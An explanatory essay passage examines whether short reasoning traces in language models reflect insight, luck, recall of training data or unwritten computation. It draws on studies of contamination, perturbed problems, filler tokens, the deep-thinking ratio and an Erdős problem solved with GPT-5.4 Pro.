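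The formula also assumes what it is meant to explain, since the shorter average for correct traces is one of its inputs. It can predict an advantage for short traces where there is none. The blind search with a cut-off has α = 0.556, means of 4.3 and 7.1 blocks, and standard deviations of 2.7 and 3.4. From these, the formula predicts 79% accuracy for attempts that finish in block one and 39% for those that finish in block eight, but the true accuracy is 71% for both.

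Agarwal and colleagues also consider an ideal model that never makes a wrong step. They argue that each of its traces is either correct or unfinished, so the shortest finished one is the best choice, and they expect stronger models to come closer to this ideal. However, if every finished trace is correct, choosing the shortest saves tokens but does not improve accuracy.

### Errors that accumulate

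Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, explain the effect by the size of a model's steps. In their model, a task consists of T operations, such as additions, which a trace divides equally among N steps. A step can fail in two ways. The model may set up the wrong sub-question, with probability T/C, where C is a constant. It may also answer the sub-question wrongly, with probability T/(NM), where a larger M means a more capable model. The chance that every step succeeds gives the accuracy

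A(N) = α[(1 − T/C)(1 − T/(NM))]ᴺ,

where α is a constant. With few steps, each one is hard. With many, there are more chances to set up a wrong sub-question. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls as N grows, and it is highest at

N* = TZ / (M(Z + 1)),

where Z is the solution below −1 of Z × e^Z = −(1 − T/C)/e. (The paper's formula for Z has a misprint, and this is the value that maximises A.)

 

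Because Z depends only on T/C, doubling M halves the best length. With T = 12 and C = 1,200, for example, the best length is 15.5 steps for M = 6, 7.7 for M = 12 and 3.9 for M = 24. This is the basis for the claim that stronger models do best with shorter traces, which Wu and colleagues call a simplicity bias.

They tested the claim on Qwen2.5 models and the hardest level of MATH. For each model they picked 30 questions at random and generated 60 solutions to each, varying the length as much as possible. The best length fell from 14 steps for the model with 1.5 billion parameters to 4 for the one with 72 billion. They also trained small models on chains of additions, where a trace can add one number at a time or several. Reinforcement learning on tasks with 24 additions moved one of these models towards five-step solutions, which were right 96% of the time, compared with 68% for 24-step solutions.

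Unlike the blind search, this theory explains the low accuracy of very short attempts, which Marjanović and colleagues found in DeepSeek-R1 and two newer models. But it leaves out backtracking, so it includes no search that insight could replace. A model that adds five numbers in one step has a shorter trace than one that adds them one at a time, but neither trace reflects insight into the problem. The theory mainly adds that correct traces can also be short because a stronger model can do more in each step.

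The exact form of the theory is also uncertain. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) uses a different starting point to derive a best length that falls as capability rises. It notes that Wu and colleagues rely on specific assumptions about how errors grow with difficulty. In its tests on AIME, the most difficult condition had no clear best length, although longer reasoning could still lower accuracy.

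### Problems from the training data

A model can also recall an answer instead of searching for it. Researchers call a test contaminated if its problems, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, checked for this by showing models only the first part of a problem. In one MATH-500 problem, the task is to find how many positive integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the problem word for word and then answered it correctly.

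Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and answered correctly in 53.6%. The rates for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test from May 2025, the Qwen model reproduced none of the problems and answered 2% correctly. It completed 20% of the AIME 2024 problems and none from AIME 2025.

These results matter for research on trace length, much of which uses Qwen2.5 models and MATH problems. *When More is Less* used that combination when it found the fall from 14 steps to 4. Larger models usually memorise more of their training data, so they may have recalled some of the four-step solutions.

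A model can also rely partly on recall when a problem is new to it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three questions of a certain type with one that has seen 10,000. A new question of that type may require real reasoning from the first model and only "muscle memory" from the second.

A full trace can hide the fact that a model recalled the answer. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) made models answer without reasoning, both on original problems and on versions with different wording or different numbers. In one original problem, six books form a 12-inch stack, at 80 pages to the inch, and the model must find the average number of pages per book. The version with different numbers has five notebooks in a 15-inch stack, at 90 pages to the inch. The MATH problems below were in both models' training data, while GSM1K is a set of word problems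 published after both models were trained.

| Model and test | Original | Reworded | New numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K | 23.3% | not tested | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K | 16.0% | not tested | 18.3% |

Changing the numbers in MATH problems lowered each model's accuracy by 17 or 18 points, but it made almost no difference on GSM1K. When the models reasoned in full, they did equally well on the original and altered problems, so their accuracy no longer showed any sign of recall.

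Forced answers have the same weakness, because a model that answers correctly after a single step may have known the answer before it wrote anything. Uniform answers aren't a reliable sign of recall either. Lan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning encourages varied reasoning, so a model can reach a memorised answer by a different route each time.

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) checks for memorisation without altering the problems. It compares the probability a model assigns to a problem's text with and without another problem from the same test placed before it. The extra problem usually raises the probability of unfamiliar text, but it can lower the probability of memorised text by disrupting recall.

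### Does recall explain the link?

A model that can recall an answer can write a short trace, but it may still write a long one, as QwQ-32B-Preview did for 2 + 3. Recall can contribute to a correlation between brevity and correctness within a problem only if it succeeds in some attempts and fails in others, so luck is still involved.

New competitions provide a more direct test of recall. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, using human results to adjust for difficulty. Many models did 10 to 20% better on the 2024 problems than expected after this adjustment, and QwQ-32B-Preview did about 40% better. The difference was much smaller for HMMT, which is less well known. Results on AIME 2024 alone are therefore weak evidence about insight.

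DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month before AIME 2025. In the *First Finish Search* results, R1's first attempt to finish solved 24 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, and its last solved 17. On the 2024 problems, the figures were 26 and 21. The advantage of short traces was at least as large on the new problems, so memorised answers are unlikely to be its main cause in R1. They may still contribute, because Balunovic and colleagues found eight of the 2025 problems online in a similar form. Recall of familiar methods, or luck, could also explain some of the advantage.

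### Altered problems

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes how altered problems can distinguish recall from reasoning. A model that reasons should change its answer when the problem's meaning changes, but not when only the wording does. A model that relies on memory may do the opposite.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, had 12 annotators alter 279 of the hardest MATH problems in two ways. A simple alteration keeps the original method and changes the answer. A hard one changes the text just as slightly, but the original method no longer works. These are the results for four of the 18 models:

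| Model | Original | Simple alteration | Hard alteration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath-13B shows the clearest evidence of recall. Its accuracy on problems from MATH's training set fell from 32.3% to 7.3% after a simple alteration to the problems, while its accuracy on test-set problems rose from 5.2% to 7.8%. The model had apparently learned particular problems and little that it could apply to others.

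o1-mini lost nothing from the simple alterations, so it had not just memorised answers. Its drop of 16 points on the hard ones is more difficult to interpret, because those problems also need more advanced mathematics. Huang and colleagues read 20 of its errors and attributed about 40% to memorised methods.

In one of their examples, three of the ten people at a round table give presentations. The original problem is to find the chance that the three sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the altered problem, the three present in order, and the task is to find the chance that the second presenter sits next to both the first and the third, which is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced this to the original problem and answered 1/12. It was right in half of 20 attempts, and about 30% of its mistakes were of this kind. Such a trace can be short and free of dead ends because the model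 has applied a familiar method without checking that it fits.

All these models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The distinction between the two kinds of alteration is still useful, because a model can solve problems with the simple kind using only a memorised method.

### Length as a sign of familiarity

If familiar problems need less writing, a short trace may show only that the problem resembles the training data. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested this with mazes, whose difficulty they could measure exactly by counting the steps taken by A*, a standard search algorithm. They trained a 380-million-parameter model from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each paired with a record of those steps.

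The model solved 80% of 1,000 new mazes from the same generator, and the length of its traces roughly followed the difficulty. But it solved only five of 100 grids with no walls, where it just had to walk to the goal. Many of its traces on these grids were far too long, and some ran to the 32,000-token limit. On another unfamiliar type of maze, the link between length and difficulty disappeared.

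Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how close a problem is to the training data rather than on how much computation it needs. The results on open grids support this conclusion, because these were the easiest problems but produced some of the longest traces. However, nearly all of those traces failed, so they may show how much a model writes when it can't solve a problem rather than how much it writes to solve an unfamiliar one. The model had also learned by imitating one algorithm's records, while reasoning models learn from rewards on a wide range of problems.

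*MSCR* (2025) reports something similar in mathematics. Models usually wrote longer responses after small changes to the wording of GSM8K and MATH-500 questions. The average length roughly doubled for some models, and some reasoning models wrote more than ten times as much on individual questions. The gemma2 models showed almost no change. If the mathematics stayed the same, the extra length can't reflect a harder problem. But odd wording can make a question ambiguous, and models may have written some of the extra text to work out what it meant.

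### Evidence for insight over luck and recall

Short, correct traces would be better evidence of insight if they appeared in most attempts and survived changes to the problem. The first condition counts against luck, and the second against recall. As with the chessboard variants, the changes should include one that defeats the original idea. For the n² + 45 problem, three would be enough to start with:

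| New problem: when is this a perfect square? | Answer | What a short, correct trace would count against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| n² + 77 | n = 2 and 38 | A memorised answer |
| n² + 10,007 | n = 5,003 | Trying values in turn |
| 2n² + 45 | Never | Factorising out of habit |

The second problem is easy with the factorisation because 10,007 is prime, so it has only one factor pair, whereas a model that tries values in order has to test thousands. The third needs a different idea, which is to compare remainders after dividing by 8. An odd square always leaves 1, while 2n² + 45 is odd and leaves 5 or 7, so it is never a square.

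Each explanation predicts a different pattern over about 20 attempts at each problem. If the model was lucky, only a minority of its traces would be short and correct, and the results would vary from one attempt to the next. A model that had memorised the answer would fail on all three new problems. A model that had memorised the method would write short, correct traces for the first two, but it would still start the third with the factorisation and then either fail or write a long trace. A model that recognises when the factorisation helps would write short, correct traces for the first two in nearly every attempt, and would start the third differently.

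A model could also pass all three because its training included many problems about remainders. New competition problems make this less likely but don't rule it out, since they also draw on known techniques. Mathematicians learn techniques from earlier problems too, so such training wouldn't rule out insight. Applying a technique equally often whether or not the problem has the feature that makes it work would be evidence against insight.

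## Work that the token count does not show

A model can also write a short, correct trace because it did much of the work without writing it down. Most of a language model's computation happens between one token and the next, and the token count is only the number of times this process was repeated. Fewer tokens can therefore mean that the model did less work, or that it did the same work in fewer steps.

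### What happens between two tokens

A language model is a stack of layers. The model holds a long list of numbers for each position in the text, and each layer updates each list using that list and those at earlier positions. After the last layer, the list at the final position gives the probabilities for the next token. Running through all the layers once is called a forward pass.

A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses. A model that uses 10 billion parameters and writes 3,000 tokens performs about 6 × 10¹³ operations. One that uses 100 billion parameters and writes 500 tokens performs more, about 10 × 10¹³, although its trace is a sixth as long.

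A single pass has trouble with a long series of steps that each need the result of the one before, because the number of layers is fixed. A longer prompt adds positions, which work side by side, but no layers. Writing a token gets around the limit, since the next pass can start from what the last one produced. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, turn this into a theorem. They define a task's ceiling as the highest accuracy that any procedure of fixed depth can reach on it, and prove that a model can't exceed the ceiling once its trace is gone:

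accuracy lost by erasing the trace ≥ accuracy with the trace − ceiling.

One of their tests amounts to tracking an object with 60 possible orientations through a list of rotations. Small models that wrote down the orientation after every rotation always got the final one right, for lists of up to 128 rotations. With filler in place of their traces, they were right 1.5 to 1.9% of the time, about as often as guessing (1.7%).

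Models trained to work without a trace could still follow part of the list. Two layers were enough for about 8 rotations, four for about 30 and eight for about 110. A network can do this by combining neighbouring rotations in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, which takes far fewer layers than there are rotations. A single pass can therefore contain many steps that never appear in the text, and a deeper network can fit in more.

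He and colleagues also trained models to write down only some of the orientations, and none did better than guessing. They take this as evidence that a useful trace must grow with the input. But their four-layer model could follow about 30 rotations in one pass, so combining two should have been easy. The failure probably comes from the training rather than a lack of depth.

The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, so it doesn't give the number of tokens that a particular competition problem needs. Experiments on real problems are more useful for that. He et al. erased the traces of three R1 distillations and Qwen3-32B. The models still solved 13 to 33% of MATH-500, some of it perhaps from memory, but Qwen3-32B solved none of the AIME problems. With the first 25, 50 or 75% of its traces kept on AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B answered 13, 33 and 60% of the problems correctly. These figures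 are slightly below the share of problems whose answer had already appeared in the kept text (16, 38 and 68%).

Qwen3-32B could therefore do little of the work on AIME problems without writing it out. On MATH-500, Zhai and colleagues found that forcing an answer after the first step often produced a correct one. Unwritten work seems to matter much more on problems that are easy for the model.

### Answers with no written reasoning

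The most direct way to measure the work a model does without writing it down is to make it answer immediately. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) did this in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, using 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from Hungarian high-school contests and MATHCOUNTS, a contest for middle-school students. Told to answer with only a number, Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right, compared with 91% when it could use up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

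The model solved a problem that asks how many ways there are to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The answer is 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105. It got the wrong answer when asked how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11, of which there are eight. The answer 105 doesn't show whether the model recognised the structure of the problem, multiplied four numbers or remembered the result. A trace with no tokens therefore gives no evidence of insight, even though it contains no visible search.

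Greenblatt chose obscure sources because Opus 4.5 had probably memorised many of the problems in the usual ones, MATH and past AIME papers. It answered 80 to 90% of those problems without any reasoning and did equally well on easy and hard ones. If it had been working the answers out, it should have made more errors on the hard ones.

Extra text with no relevant content made some models more accurate. In one condition, the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the problem. In another, the problem appeared five times.

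| Model | Immediate answer | After counting to 300 | Problem given five times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 9.7% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 18.4% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.1% | 38.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |

The ability to benefit from filler tokens is fairly new. According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from them. In newer models, the extra positions seem to allow more parallel computation. When the prompt said there would be filler but included none, Opus 4.5's accuracy was 45.8%, so the wording of the instructions didn't cause the improvement. The problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and Greenblatt couldn't rule out that filler helps only with arithmetic.

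Giving Opus 4.5 the question again made it more accurate, so a reasoning model that restates the question may not just be padding its trace. Some text that looks redundant may give the network room to compute, at least when the model has little other text to work with.

In a second post, *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), Greenblatt estimated the difficulty of the problems that models can solve when they answer immediately. Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that would take a strong high-school student 3.5 minutes, and this time had been doubling roughly every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated how long a student would need. If the trend has continued, the figure for late 2026 would be about nine minutes. This may be harder to check on the newest models, because *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison*, which lists the settings of four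 OpenAI models, shows no setting without reasoning for GPT-6 Astra.

As a model gets better at combining steps, its traces can get shorter while its methods stay just as routine. For example, one of Wu and colleagues' small models learned to do several additions in one step.

Some experimental models replace most of the written steps with lists of numbers that they pass from one step to the next. A reader who counted the written tokens of such a model would learn almost nothing about how much it had searched. In a speed test, *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) reports 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning at 3.9 times the speed. Earlier methods reached 94% at twice the speed, or 91% at 3.9 times. The paper's other tests use grade-school word problems, so it isn't evidence about competition mathematics.

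### Comparing one model with another

Token counts are especially hard to compare across models, because models can differ in both the work they do per token and their writing style. Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025), in *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*, made an early comparison using the 4,428 olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. They tested OpenAI's o1-mini, its successor o3-mini at medium effort, and o3-mini at high effort. Another model graded the answers.

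o3-mini at medium effort was more accurate than o1-mini, and on the problems that each answered correctly, the two had almost the same distribution of reasoning tokens. High effort added about 4 percentage points of accuracy but more than doubled the number of tokens, including on problems that medium effort could already solve.

Ballon and colleagues summarise the result as o3-mini thinking harder, not longer. The data support the claim that it doesn't think longer, but they don't establish whether it did more work per token, chose better approaches or simply knew more mathematics. OpenAI didn't publish the reasoning traces that might have helped to answer that question. The comparison is also a counterexample to the idea that a better model must reason more briefly.

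With each extra 1,000 tokens in a trace, accuracy fell by 3.16 percentage points for o1-mini, 1.96 for o3-mini at medium effort and 0.81 for o3-mini at high effort. The two o3-mini figures differ mainly because high effort makes every trace longer. If all traces doubled in length and nothing else changed, a fall of 1.96 points per 1,000 tokens would become 0.98.

These estimates control for difficulty by comparing problems that share a subject and one of four difficulty tiers. This is a weaker control than comparing attempts at the same problem, because difficulty still varies within a tier. If o1-mini solved one problem in a tier 90% of the time with 4,000 tokens and another 58% of the time with 14,000, that difference would be enough to produce its whole fall in accuracy. The tiers also reflect how hard people find the problems, and a model may find different ones hard. GPT-4o, which Ballon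 and colleagues also tested, did better on the hardest tier than on the two middle ones.

Changes in token use are equally mixed among 2026 models. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both at maximum effort. On a general index, the two score the same, but GPT-6 Astra uses about 10% fewer output tokens. On a coding index, it scores 2 points higher with a third of the tokens. Mathematics scores also rose. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a record score of 170 on its mathematics index. Wei Linhua (2026) reports in *AGI来没来不好说，但GPT-6真把Token省下来了* that the model also scored 98 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems.

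None of these figures gives both tokens and accuracy for the same mathematics problems, so they don't show whether GPT-6 Astra solves mathematics in fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol did. They also don't show how much computation each token takes. OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra, possibly because each token takes more computation, but a company can set a higher price for other reasons.

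### Looking inside the layers

One response to these problems is to measure the network's activity directly. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose the deep-thinking ratio, which is the share of tokens whose prediction settles only in the network's last layers.

First, they convert the list of numbers after each layer into probabilities for the next token, which the model normally does only after the last layer. This gives a provisional prediction for every layer.

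Second, they measure how far each provisional prediction q is from the final one p, using a quantity called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = H((p + q)/2) − H(p)/2 − H(q)/2,

where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. D is 0 when the two predictions are identical. If entropy is in bits, D is 1 when they have no tokens in common.

Third, they find the first layer where D is at most 0.5 and say the token settles there. Fourth, they count the token as deep-thinking if that layer is at least 85% of the way through the network. The ratio is the number of deep-thinking tokens divided by the length of the output.

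For example, a 20-layer model might be completing "7 + 6 =". Its final prediction gives 90% to 13 and 10% to 12. Up to layer 16, its provisional prediction gives 10% to 13 and 90% to 12, so D is 0.53. At layer 17 it gives 50% to each, and D drops to 0.15. The token settles at layer 17, exactly 85% of the way through the model, so it counts. It wouldn't count if it had settled one layer earlier.

Chen, Peng and colleagues give an example where this behaves as hoped. Words such as "and" and "is" settle early, while numbers after an equals sign settle late. An answer of 13 settles sooner once it has appeared in the text.

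They then collected 25 responses to each question from eight model settings on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and the science questions of GPQA. For each setting and test, they sorted the responses into five groups by deep-thinking ratio and calculated the correlation between the ratio and each group's average accuracy. The average correlation was 0.687, compared with −0.594 for response length.

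A correlation of −0.594 for length is the same as one of +0.594 for brevity, so the gap between those figures is smaller than it may seem. On the three mathematics tests alone, the average correlation is 0.63 for the ratio and −0.61 for length. The ratio does better than brevity in 15 of the 24 combinations of setting and mathematics test, so its higher overall average comes mainly from the science questions.

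Correlations computed from five group averages also tend to be large. If accuracy in the five groups were 60, 61, 62, 63 and 64%, the correlation would be 1, even though the ratio would barely help predict whether a given response is right. The paper also describes sorting all the responses to a test together rather than within each question. Each group would then mix problems of different difficulty, so both correlations could partly reflect which problems are hard.

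Longer responses were more accurate in only three of the 32 combinations, and all three come from gpt-oss-120b at low effort. That setting produces short traces, so its shortest attempts may often have stopped too early.

### A test within problems

The paper's voting experiment is better evidence because it compares attempts at the same problem. Chen, Peng and colleagues collected 48 attempts at each problem. They kept the shortest half, the longest half or a half selected by deep-thinking ratio, then took the majority answer. The table gives averages over ten trials.

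| Model and test | Single attempt | Vote of all 48 | Shortest half | Longest half | Highest-ratio half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2024 | 81.6% | 92.7% | 88.0% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | 80.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% | 86.7% | 94.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b, HMMT 2025 | 62.6% | 80.0% | 77.3% | 73.3% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 86.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
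| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 81.2% | 86.7% | 90.0% | 85.3% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 55.7% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 52.7% | 66.7% |

Choosing by ratio beats choosing by shortness in five of the six rows and ties in the sixth. The largest gap, 7.4 points for gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, is about two problems out of 30. So the ratio seems to contain information about correctness that length doesn't. Its advantage over a vote of all 48 attempts is much smaller, at most 3.4 points. For gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025 the advantage is 2 points, though the paper elsewhere gives 90.0% for the full vote, which would make it nearly 5. The paper doesn't include a vote among a random half of the attempts, which would be a useful comparison.

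The shortest half also beats the longest half in every row, so brevity still predicts correctness to some extent in these newer models, though the difference is only 0.6 points for gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025.

### Whether late settling measures thought

In the voting experiment, Chen, Peng and colleagues calculated the ratio from only the first 50 tokens of each attempt. On AIME 2025, this gave 94.7% accuracy, compared with 94.0% for the whole trace and 92 to 93% for prefixes of 100 to 2,000 tokens. In 50 tokens a model has usually done little more than restate the problem and choose some notation, so the ratio at that point may indicate a good start, but it doesn't measure how much thought went into the solution.

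The paper also prints parts of two attempts by gpt-oss-120b at a geometry problem from AIME 2025. In the problem, a small circle touches a larger one from the inside, and a rectangle is inside the small one. Two triangles have equal areas, and the task is to find the rectangle's area.

| | Correct attempt | Wrong attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | 3,725 | 27,724 |
| Deep-thinking ratio | 19.0% | 13.9% |
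| Deep-thinking tokens (ratio × tokens) | about 710 | about 3,850 |

If late settling measures thought, the wrong attempt contains more than five times as much thought as the correct one, but at a lower ratio to its length. The ratio could be lower because the wrong attempt is long and contains more routine text, in which case it partly measures padding.

Both attempts place the circles at the same coordinates. In the correct one, the terms containing wh cancel, where w and h are the rectangle's sides, so the condition on the triangles becomes 12w = 24h and the rest takes a few lines. The wrong attempt reaches an equation that won't factorise and ends with a guess. The correct attempt was shorter because its algebra came out simply, which may reflect insight or only the absence of a mistake.

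A higher deep-thinking ratio goes with higher accuracy when comparing attempts, but this relationship reverses when comparing effort settings. When gpt-oss-120b runs at higher effort, its accuracy rises and its ratio falls. Chen, Peng and colleagues suggest that the model then spreads its computation over more tokens and needs less depth for each. This explanation is plausible, but it would mean that a low ratio can go with more total work. They caution against comparing ratios between models or settings.

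The result also depends on the distance measure. For gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, the correlation with accuracy is 0.87 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence but −0.70 with the related Kullback–Leibler divergence. The paper argues that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is unstable when early predictions spread their probability over many tokens. That is a good reason to prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but ideally a measure of thought's correlation with accuracy should not change sign when a similar formula is used.

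Every token passes through all the layers, whether its prediction settles early or late. A late change in the prediction might be the end of a calculation, or the network might be converting a result it already had into a form that can produce a word. The paper cites research suggesting that later layers mostly refine predictions. The deep-thinking ratio is useful for choosing among attempts, but it isn't yet a measure of how much a model has worked out.

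### The same steps in fewer words

Two traces can also use the same method and differ in length because one uses fewer words. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* gives an example from AIME 2023. The task is to find the greatest number of apples on any of six trees, given that the numbers form an arithmetic sequence, the greatest is double the least, and the total is 990. DeepSeek-R1 used 3,104 reasoning tokens on average, and gpt-oss-120b used 268.

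Both models call the least number a and the common difference d, and both derive a = 5d from the doubling. gpt-oss-120b then writes the six terms as 5d to 10d and adds them to get 45d = 990. It finds that d is 22 and the greatest number is 220. Nous Research attributes the difference in length to heavily abbreviated language, less formatting and fewer rechecks of the result. The example doesn't show how much each contributed.

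A quicker solution uses the fact that the average of an arithmetic sequence lies halfway between its ends. Here the average is 990 / 6 = 165, so the least and greatest terms add up to 330. Since the greatest is double the least, they are 110 and 220. gpt-oss-120b's trace doesn't use this idea. It is less than a tenth as long as R1's because of how the model writes, so its brevity doesn't reflect deeper insight.

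Developers can encourage compressed wording through training, and users can ask for it, for example with Chain of Draft (2025), a prompting method that instructs the model to write as little as possible. According to He and colleagues, such compression has a limit. A model can drop checks, repetition and any step that it can redo in one pass. Accuracy falls if it also drops the remaining steps, which depend on earlier ones. The limit varies between models, because one that can do more in a single pass needs to write down fewer steps.

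It is difficult to distinguish compressed wording from a more direct search by token count alone. The graphs that Feng and colleagues made from traces could help, because they represent steps rather than words. If two traces have the same steps and the same abandoned branches, the shorter one is only more concisely worded. But a graph can't include a step that the model carried out without writing it down.

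### Problems with the count itself

The amount of text a token represents can vary between models. The comparison of GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 models, which used drawings instead of mathematics, lists the input as 16 tokens for GPT-6 Astra and 26 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It gives no reason for the difference, but the models may divide text differently, or one may receive extra instructions. GPT-6 Astra's output also ranged from 1,906 tokens at low effort to 12,638 at maximum effort, so a model's token count means little unless the effort setting is reported with it.

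Many companies also hide the traces. Nous Research compared the number of characters each model returned with the number of tokens billed. Open models returned 3 to 3.4 characters per token, which is normal for text. Gemini models returned about 1, which suggests that users saw a version condensed to a third. OpenAI's and most of Anthropic's models returned about 0.3, and the visible text didn't grow with the length of the reasoning, so users saw only a summary. Researchers therefore can't use the visible text to measure how long these models reasoned.

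The reported counts weren't reliable either. For Claude models, the figure for reasoning tokens covered only the summary, and for some other models it was larger than the total for the whole response. Nous Research therefore used billed tokens, which include the written solution as well as the trace. For a long proof, the solution could add considerably to the count.

Finally, a single answer may draw on many traces, as System B's did. In Chen, Peng and colleagues' experiment with gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, one attempt used about 6,400 tokens on average. A vote of all 48 attempts used 307,600 tokens per problem. A vote of only the half with the highest ratios, with the others stopped after 50 tokens, used 155,400. The traces counted in the vote averaged about 6,400 tokens in both cases, so the full search was 48 or 24 times as long as a typical trace.

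## Short proofs and long searches in research mathematics

The last premise of the argument from brevity is that a solution found with little search is elegant. Competition problems are a poor test of this premise, because researchers usually check only the final answer. In 2026, though, language models solved open problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, and experts publicly judged the proofs. For several of these results, we also know something about how long the model searched.

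### Erdős problem 1196

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that numbers and tracks the open problems Paul Erdős left behind. In April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave problem 1196 to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Price used a single prompt and didn't know the problem's history. An online discussion started by pr337h4m, *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, reproduces the prompt. The prompt told the model not to search the internet, described the task as a test of creative proofs, and asked for a full proof or disproof. ChatGPT showed a thinking time of 80 minutes and 17 seconds.

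The problem is about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers greater than 1 in which no member divides another. One example is {6, 10, 15}. Erdős gave each primitive set A a score,

f(A) = sum of 1/(a log a) over all a in A,

which is about 0.16 for this example. The set of all primes scores about 1.64, and Jared Duker Lichtman, now at Stanford, proved in 2022 that no primitive set scores higher. Problem 1196, which dates from 1966, concerns primitive sets of large numbers. It conjectures that if every member is at least x, the score can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. The best limit anyone had proved was about 1.40, also by Lichtman. GPT-5.4 Pro proved the conjecture.

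### How the proof works

Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, present a cleaned-up version of the proof. The eight authors include Price, Lichtman and Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles. Their proof uses a random walk that moves from a number to one of its divisors. At n, the walk divides by q with probability Λ(q)/log n, where Λ(q) is log p if q is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. From 12, it can go to three places:

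| Divide by | Next number | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6 | log 2 / log 12 = 28% |
| 4 | 3 | log 2 / log 12 = 28% |
| 3 | 4 | log 3 / log 12 = 44% |

The probabilities add up to 1 because log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12. This holds for every n, since the values of Λ(q) over all divisors q of n add up to log n. That identity is the factorisation of n into primes, written with logarithms.

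Each number on a walk divides all the earlier ones, so a walk can meet a primitive set at most once. Now suppose that walks start from many different numbers, each with some weight, and let h(n) be the total weight of the walks that pass through n. For any primitive set A,

sum of h(a) over all a in A ≤ total starting weight.

Alexeev and colleagues choose the starting weights so that h(n) is 1/(n log n) for every n from x up to some large limit. The left side is then the score of A, so it remains only to bound the total starting weight. All of this weight eventually drops below x, and each number n below x receives at most about 1/(n log x). Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/x is about log x, the total is at most about 1, which proves the conjecture.

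The limit depends largely on the choice of walk. Alexeev and colleagues note that much of the earlier work, going back to a 1935 paper by Erdős, implicitly used a different walk, which always divides by the largest prime factor. From 12 it goes to 4, then 2, then 1. With that walk, the same kind of argument gives a limit of about 1.78 instead of 1. The argument then also applies to a broader class of sets, for which 1.78 is the best possible limit. This helps explain why it could not reach 1 without further ideas.

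This fits the definition of insight well, because changing one rule made much complicated analysis unnecessary. Tao told Scientific American that the people who had looked at the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". In a comment quoted in heise online's *Creative solution*, he explains that they began by moving the problem into a continuous setting, while the AI's attempts consistently stayed with whole numbers.

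### A poor write-up of a Book proof

Lichtman called the proof a Book proof, Erdős's term of highest praise, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). But he told Scientific American that the model's raw output was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant. Lichtman and Tao then shortened the proof to bring out the main idea.

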